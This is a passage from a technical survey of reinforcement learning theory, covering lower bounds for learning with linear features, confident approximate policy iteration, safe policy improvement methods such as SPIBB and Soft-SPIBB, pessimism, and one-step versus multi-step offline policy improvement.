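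*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument, in which extrapolating from $k$ core points multiplies the root-mean-square error at those points by at most $\sqrt k$. Its linear model is exact, so more data and weaker regularisation can offset this factor. If the model is misspecified, an $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ term remains.

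### When good features are not enough

Could a better algorithm avoid the factor $\sqrt d$? In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that a problem can be exponentially hard even with good features. Their example is a binary tree with $H$ levels and two actions, where one state at the bottom gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. The transitions are deterministic and the agent knows them, so it only has to find the reward.

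The features are vectors of length 1 that are nearly at right angles to one another, so the product of any two is at most $\varepsilon$ in size. Using the rewarding state's own feature vector as the critic's weights predicts 1 there and at most $\varepsilon$ elsewhere. The features thus represent the values to within $\varepsilon$, and similar choices work for the Q-functions of all policies. But the same features work wherever the reward is, so they contain no clue to its location. Any algorithm that finds a policy within ½ of the optimum with probability 0.9 needs a number of runs of order

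$$\min\big\{|\mathcal S|,\ 2^H,\ e^{d\varepsilon^2/16}\big\},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The bound is exponential in $H$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $\sqrt{H/d}$. With 30 levels and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the last term reaches $2^{30}$, about a billion, at around 33,000 features.

Lattimore and colleagues reduce the problem to a single choice among many actions with noiseless rewards. For any tolerance $\delta>\varepsilon$, there are feature sets, with enough actions, for which finding an action within $\delta$ of the best takes an expected

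$$\tfrac12\exp\Big(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)^2\Big)$$

queries or more. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$, however, about $4d\ln\ln d+16$ queries are enough for every feature set. With 801 features, getting within $2\varepsilon$ can take 36 billion queries, while getting within $82\varepsilon$ takes about 6,100.

Ordinary regression has no such threshold, because its test points come from the same distribution as its training data. Its average squared error is of order $d/N+\varepsilon^2$ after $N$ samples, with no factor of $d$ on the representation error. A greedy step instead picks the action with the highest predicted value, which may be one where the critic extrapolates badly.

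*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) reconciles the lower bound with earlier guarantees of efficient learning. The hard example with $m$ actions requires $\varepsilon\sqrt d\ge\sqrt{8\ln m}$. With that many features relative to the allowed error, one can build the features without knowing anything about the rewards. If instead $\varepsilon\sqrt d\le0.01$, an algorithm can find an action within ¼ of the best in at most $3d\ln(1+1/(d\varepsilon^2))$ trials. For 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.001$, that bound is about 2,800 trials, regardless of the number of actions. A few features can achieve such a small error only if they contain information about the rewards.

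Neither condition applies between these two regimes. Van Roy and Dong's argument builds on the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how long a sequence of observations can be when each one is hard to predict from those before it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that guarantees based on this quantity are sometimes too loose to describe how much data a problem needs.

### One horizon factor or two

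In a sequential problem, the horizon multiplies the factor $\sqrt d$. Lattimore and colleagues analyse approximate policy iteration (API) with a simulator that can start from any state-action pair. In each round, the algorithm estimates values at the core points from simulated runs, then extends the estimates to all other pairs by least squares. The final loss is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$. Lattimore and colleagues believed that the squared horizon could not be improved, but later planning algorithms removed one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

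Weisz, György and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs*, did so by changing when the policy switches actions. Suppose every estimate is within $\omega$ of $Q^\pi$. Confident approximate policy iteration (CAPI) switches to the greedy action only in states where

$$\max_a\hat Q(s,a)-\omega\ >\ \hat Q(s,\pi(s))+\omega,$$

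and otherwise keeps the old action. Every switch is then a true improvement, so no state's value can fall. Where CAPI doesn't switch, the old action is within $4\omega$ of the best one, and where it does, the new action is within $2\omega$. Therefore

$$V^{\pi_{k+1}}=T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_{k+1}}\ \ge\ T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_k}\ \ge\ TV^{\pi_k}-4\omega,$$

and the worst-state loss satisfies $L_{k+1}\le\gamma L_k+4\omega$. It approaches at most $4\omega/(1-\gamma)$. API's recursion has an extra horizon factor because a greedy switch may lower the policy's value. At $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier on the critic's error falls from 20,000 to 400.

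CAPI requires a known value of $\omega$, and its safe rule can reject real improvements. In the one-state example with $\omega=0.11$, the gap is only 0.2 even with perfect estimates, below the required 0.22, so a policy that starts with B never switches to A. CAPI also needs more memory, by a factor of about the effective horizon, because the latest policy may depend on an action chosen many rounds earlier.

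The non-stationary policies of Scherrer and Lesner achieve a similar horizon factor, but the features may fit the Q-functions of such policies poorly, which would increase $\varepsilon$. CAPI avoids this by keeping its policies stationary.

The full planning algorithm, CAPI-QPI-Plan, needs only local access to a simulator, meaning it can return to states it has already seen but can't jump to others. The table compares it with MC-LSPI, the planner of Lattimore and colleagues, and with two methods that Yin and colleagues introduced in 2022. The table omits constants and logarithms, and sets the target accuracy equal to $\varepsilon$.

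| Planner | Simulator queries | Policy loss | Simulator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-LSPI (policy iteration) | $d/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Any state |
| Confident MC-LSPI (policy iteration) | $d^2/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Local |
| Confident MC-Politex | $d/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^5)$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$ | Local |
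| CAPI-QPI-Plan | $d/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$ | Local |

Politex reaches the better loss but needs more queries, because its $1/\sqrt K$ rate requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ policies. CAPI-QPI-Plan evaluates only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Weisz and colleagues also prove that no planner can do much better on the loss. For $\gamma\ge7/12$ and $d\ge3$, there are problems in which guaranteeing a loss of at most $\alpha$ with probability 0.92 or more takes at least

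$$\exp\Big(c\,\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{\alpha^2(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)$$

queries for some constant $c>0$, even with access to any state. The theorem covers values of $\alpha$ below a threshold that depends on $\gamma$ and is about 0.12 at $\gamma=0.9$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The exponent becomes large once $\alpha$ is well below $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$.

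## Staying close to a baseline policy when the data are fixed

Planners such as CAPI can rerun a simulator wherever an estimate is poor. Offline reinforcement learning must work from a fixed dataset that an earlier policy collected, often because trying new actions would be slow or dangerous. Conservative offline methods limit how far the new policy may move from a baseline policy $\pi_b$, usually the one that collected the data.

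### Why fixed data make errors worse

Maximisation bias is strongest for the actions with the noisiest value estimates, which in a fixed dataset are usually those the baseline rarely took. Suppose the baseline almost always takes an action with a reward of 1, and the data contain one trial of each of 20 other actions. Each of these gives a reward of 10 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 0.5. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them gave 10 on its only trial, in which case the greedy policy will always choose such an action. An online agent would soon correct the estimate by trying the action again, but with fixed data the estimate stays at 10.

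More data from the same policy may not help, because a larger dataset also includes the first one or two samples of even rarer actions. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, tested this on a 25-state grid with four actions, repeating the experiment 100,000 times. Standard offline learning, which estimates a model from the data and solves it exactly, beat the baseline on average. But the gain didn't rise steadily with dataset size, and the worst 1% of runs were sometimes very poor even with very large datasets.

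### Safe policy improvement

A safe policy improvement method must return a policy that, with high probability, is at most slightly worse than the baseline:

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the tolerated loss and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure. Copying the baseline always satisfies this condition, so the aim is to find the best policy that also satisfies it.

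One approach considers every model consistent with the data and picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) proves that this policy is at least as good as the baseline if the true model is among those considered. The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every model, so the largest worst-case gain can't be negative. However, the optimisation is NP-hard.

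Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, takes much less computation. It calls a state-action pair rare if the pair occurs fewer than $N$ times in the data. The new policy must give every rare pair exactly the baseline's probability. Policy iteration in the estimated model then allocates the remaining probability. The table shows one such step in a state where actions 1 and 4 are rare.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Greedy | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
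|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rare) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 (rare) | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The greedy policy puts all its probability on action 4, whose high value estimate comes from few samples. The relaxed version may lower the baseline's probability for a rarely sampled action but not raise it. This version has no guarantee, though it usually did better in the experiments.

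### How large the threshold must be

Let $\hat J$ be the return in the estimated model, $V_{\max}$ a bound on the size of any return, and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the SPIBB policy satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)-\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac2N\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}.$$

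The proof must show that the estimated model is accurate for every policy that SPIBB allows, even though some pairs have hardly any data. All these policies give rare pairs the same probabilities as the baseline does. The proof therefore merges each well-sampled action with any rare baseline actions that follow it, up to the next well-sampled action. The baseline collected the data, so the dataset contains at least $N$ examples of each of these compound actions. If $e$ is the square root in the bound, the estimated return of any allowed policy is off by at most $2eV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The baseline is also an allowed policy, so the error in the gain is at most twice that.

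In the grid problem, $\gamma=0.95$ and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so $V_{\max}=1$. With $\delta=0.05$, keeping the last term below 0.1 takes $N\approx33$ million samples of each state-action pair the policy may change. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the optimal policy's is 0.6, so even if the estimated gain were the full 0.2, certifying any improvement would take more than 8 million samples of each. The two-room problem has only four state-action pairs, but limiting the loss to 1 still takes about 8 million samples of each.

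The experiments used thresholds $N$ such as 10 or 20. At $N=20$, the last term is 128 in a problem where no return exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't explain why the method worked. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that choosing $N$ by hand is still common.

Part of the excess comes from the factor $2^{|\mathcal S|}$, which allows for every action leading to every state. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) avoid this factor by rewriting each random transition as a chain of two-way choices, so the required $N$ grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of linearly. This helps most in large problems. In the 25-state grid, about 11 million samples per pair would be required even without the factor. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the requirement by using known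 relationships between transition probabilities.

In the grid experiments, the relaxed version stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. On random problems with 50 states and a poor baseline, standard offline learning was safe and better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided large losses in the worst runs.

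### Softer limits and unknown baselines

SPIBB treats a pair with $N-1$ samples as unknown and one with $N$ as reliable. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this cutoff with an error budget $B$ in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\ \le\ B,\qquad e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}},$$

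where $n(s,a)$ is the number of samples. In the grid problem with $B=0.5$, Soft-SPIBB may move all the probability from one action with 400 samples to another with 400. If the second action has only 4 samples, it may move just 22%.

The safety proof uses the performance difference lemma with the baseline as the old policy. With high probability, $e(s,a)V_{\max}$ bounds the error in the baseline's estimated Q-values, so the estimated advantage of the new policy is off by at most $BV_{\max}$ in any state. If that estimated advantage is nonnegative everywhere, the new policy loses at most $BV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Only the baseline's Q-function has to be accurate, so $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ doesn't appear. Even so, limiting the loss to 0.1 in the grid requires $B=0.005$, and a complete switch between two equally well-sampled actions then needs 2.7 million samples of each.

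The first improvement step from the baseline meets the advantage condition, but later steps may not. For later steps, Nadjahi and colleagues assumed that the average uncertainty one step ahead is less than $1/\gamma$ times the current uncertainty. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption can fail at any discount factor. If a state leads to $m$ final states with equal probability, each gets about $1/m$ of the samples, so the uncertainty grows by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. At $\gamma=0.9$, two final states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues restored the guarantee by enforcing the advantage condition in every round, but found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

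Both methods need the baseline's action probabilities, which may be unknown if, for example, people made the decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from the action frequencies in the data. This adds an error term to the bound, and no choice of $N$ or $B$ can reduce that term. In the grid problem, about 25 million complete runs would bring it down to 0.1.

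They also tested neural versions on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and velocities. These versions replace exact counts with a measure of how many similar states appear in the data, and the guarantees no longer apply. The table covers 1,000 datasets of each size, and "improved" means the policy beat the baseline's average return of 2.27.

| Method | Improved, 3,000 transitions | Average return | Improved, 10,000 transitions | Average return |
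|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |
| Reward penalty for rare actions | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, baseline estimated by a network | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB, known baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB, baseline estimated by a network | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |

Not knowing the baseline matters much more with the smaller dataset. With the larger one, the reward penalty has a higher average score than SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but the worst 1% of its policies score below 0.23, while the worst 1% for SPIBB score below 2.15.

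*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to online deep learning. Each update stays near the current policy, and the guarantee depends on how well a learned model predicts rewards and transitions. On 57 Atari games, the resulting algorithm matched or exceeded PPO. Because the algorithm keeps collecting data, these results don't establish how well such guarantees work offline.

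### Testing a candidate before using it

Thomas and colleagues proposed a different safeguard in 2015, called high-confidence policy improvement. This method trains a candidate policy on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The test uses importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by the probability of its actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the baseline. The candidate replaces the baseline only if a lower confidence bound on the weighted average return exceeds the baseline's return.

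The test works with infinitely many states and needs neither an accurate critic nor a model of the environment. Its weakness is high variance. Suppose the baseline picks between two actions with equal probability and the candidate picks one of them 90% of the time. The average squared weight is 1.64 after one step but about 20,000 after 20 steps. The test may then need about 20,000 times as many runs as measuring the candidate's return by deploying it.

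According to Simão and colleagues, confidence bounds based on concentration inequalities tend to be too cautious, those that assume a normal distribution are invalid for small samples, and bootstrap bounds, which resample the data, tend to be too optimistic. In Laroche and colleagues' grid experiments, high-confidence testing was nearly safe but stayed well below the optimal return. Both groups helped develop SPIBB, a competing method.

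### Pessimism

Scholl and colleagues distinguish methods that restrict the policy, as SPIBB does, from methods that lower the values of uncertain actions. The second approach is called pessimism. Suppose that $L(\pi)$ is a lower confidence bound on the return that holds for all policies at once, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest bound. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ L(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ L(\pi)\ =\ J(\pi)-\big[J(\pi)-L(\pi)\big].$$

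So $\hat\pi$ can be worse than $\pi$ by at most the amount that $L$ underestimates the value of $\pi$. Uncertainty about other policies doesn't increase this possible loss, because $L$ never overestimates their values.

With a table of states and actions, one can compute such a bound by subtracting a penalty $u(s,a)$ from each estimated reward. The penalty must cover the error that the estimated reward and transition probabilities can cause in one Bellman backup. Adding up these errors along a run gives

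$$J(\pi)-L(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[u(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^\pi$ is the occupancy of $\pi$ over state-action pairs. The penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, so only the pairs that $\pi$ visits need many samples. If $\pi$ visits no pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do, the possible loss relative to $\pi$ falls like $\sqrt{C/n}$ with $n$ samples. Data from a good policy are therefore enough to learn one that is nearly as good, without covering what bad policies do. API's concentrability coefficient, by contrast, covers every policy.

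However, pessimism alone can still lead to a policy worse than the baseline. If the data contain few samples of the baseline's route to the goal, the lower bound on the baseline's value may fall below that of a worse policy with more data. In Laroche and colleagues' grid experiments, maximising the worst-case return produced a policy that stayed in the centre of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Comparing each policy with the baseline in the same model avoids this problem, because uncertainty that affects both equally cancels out.

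The results are also sensitive to the size of the penalty. In the same experiments, a reward penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ worked well on average at $\kappa=0.003$. At 0.002 the method behaved like standard offline learning, and at 0.004 the learned policy did not pursue the goal.

Neural networks make the penalty harder to set because they provide no exact counts. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that uncertainty estimates taken from online exploration have generally worked poorly offline, where they need to be more accurate. Its method instead adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the values of the policy's favoured actions relative to the values of actions in the data. A count-based penalty also covers only sampling error, while RPI's certified critic covers misspecification too, if its constraints hold exactly.

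### When good coverage and a correct function class are not enough

The guarantee for pessimism above uses a separate estimate for each state-action pair, but in a large problem the critic has to generalise between states. Two conditions might then seem sufficient for a guarantee: the function class contains $Q^*$ (realisability), and the data cover every policy's state-action visits to within a constant factor (concentrability).

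Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that good data coverage and a function class containing the true Q-functions are not enough to guarantee sample-efficient learning. For any number of states $|\mathcal S|\ge9$ and any $\gamma$ between ½ and 1, they construct a family of problems with two actions and a class of two candidate Q-functions. The class contains the Q-function of every policy, not only $Q^*$, and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16. Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than about $|\mathcal S|^{1/3}$ samples loses a constant fraction of the value range on some problem in the family. The number of samples required therefore grows without limit as the state space grows, even though the coverage bound and the number of candidates stay fixed.

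The difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations, so the dataset doesn't reveal how the reachable states behave. Excluding such data helps only partly. If the data come from actual policies and the concentrability coefficient is at most $C$, for any $C\ge64$, the number of samples needed is still at least of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{|\mathcal S|^{1/3}}{(\ln|\mathcal S|)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}.$$

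The construction now relies on states that are common in the data at some time steps but that policies cannot reach at others.

These are worst-case results, and a stronger assumption avoids them. Fitted Q-iteration needs only a reasonable number of samples if the data have good coverage and the function class is closed under the Bellman operator. Adding a single function to a class can break closure, so a more flexible critic doesn't necessarily satisfy it. If the agent can instead interact with the environment, starting new runs from the data distribution, approximate policy iteration succeeds under the same coverage and representation conditions that are insufficient for any offline algorithm.

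### One improvement step or many

A simple way to limit the damage from a bad critic is to improve the policy only once. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimate the Q-function of the policy that collected the data, then take a single improvement step that keeps the new policy near the data. The critic therefore only has to evaluate the policy that collected the data.

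They compared this with a multi-step version, which fully re-estimates the Q-function after each policy improvement, and an iterative version, which alternates single gradient steps on the critic and the policy. All three used the same KL penalty for moving away from the data-collecting policy. The table shows each method's average score over three simulated walking robots from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark on which higher scores are better.

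| Data collected by | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medium-quality policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| A mixture of medium and expert policies | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| A random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

One-step improvement did clearly better on medium data and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six penalty strengths for each method and chose between them by testing in the real environment, which is often impossible in practice.

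"Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation" gives two reasons why more policy improvement steps can hurt. The first is distribution shift: the further the policy moves from the data, the fewer relevant samples there are to evaluate it. The second, which the paper calls iterative error exploitation, arises because every round reuses the same data, so the Bellman residuals are much the same each time. The critic's error is the discounted sum of these residuals along the policy's path, so they act like extra rewards, and each improvement step makes the policy better at collecting them.

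The two-room problem shows how this happens. Suppose staying in the right room gives a reward of 0, but the estimate from the few samples in the data is 2. The baseline stays in the left room and crosses back from the right. The first improvement step changes only the action in the right room, where staying now looks better than crossing back. An agent that starts on the left never goes there, so it still earns 10. The second evaluation is of a policy that stays on the right, so it counts the imaginary reward forever and values crossing from the left at 18. The second improvement step therefore sends the agent to the right, where it earns nothing. SPIBB would prevent this by keeping the baseline's action in the right room.

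If the reward of 2 were real, though, the second step would raise the return from 10 to 18. More steps spread true information as well as errors, so they help when the data cover enough states and actions to keep the errors small, which is consistent with the results on random data. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random data with medium data, surprisingly little medium data was enough for one step to do better than more steps.

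To separate the two causes, they also trained new critics on independent data from the same policy. These critics became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data, but they didn't have the original critic's bias towards overestimation. So the growing error comes from distribution shift, and the bias from reusing the data.

Stopping early doesn't help every method. Nadjahi and colleagues found that a one-step version of Soft-SPIBB was no safer in practice than the iterated version, and with large datasets it ended up further from the optimum. Soft-SPIBB defines its error budget relative to the original baseline in every round, so extra rounds can't move the policy arbitrarily far from the data.

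*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* examines whether to split one policy change into several smaller ones. It starts from TD3+BC, which trains an actor to maximise the critic while penalising its distance from the actions in the data. The multi-step version trains a chain of actors, dividing the total step size equally among them. The first actor stays near the data, and each later actor stays near the one before it. The table shows average scores on nine D4RL tasks.

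| Total step size | One actor | Two actors | Four actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 41.4 |

Smaller steps made little difference when the total step was small, but they greatly widened the range of total step sizes that worked. Only the first actor supplies the actions for the critic's bootstrapped labels, so this doesn't contradict Brandfonbrener and colleagues. With four actors, the first takes only a quarter of the total step, and the critic therefore evaluates a policy closer to the data. At total step sizes from 12 to 20, the last actor scored no better than the first, which suggests that most of the benefit there came from the first actor's smaller step. Anchoring each actor to its predecessor was also no better on average than anchoring all the later actors to the first.

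The study also used a critic whose training doesn't depend on the actor, which removes this side benefit. With this critic, extra steps helped on one varied dataset, but on two expert datasets they caused some policies to collapse where a single step had worked well.
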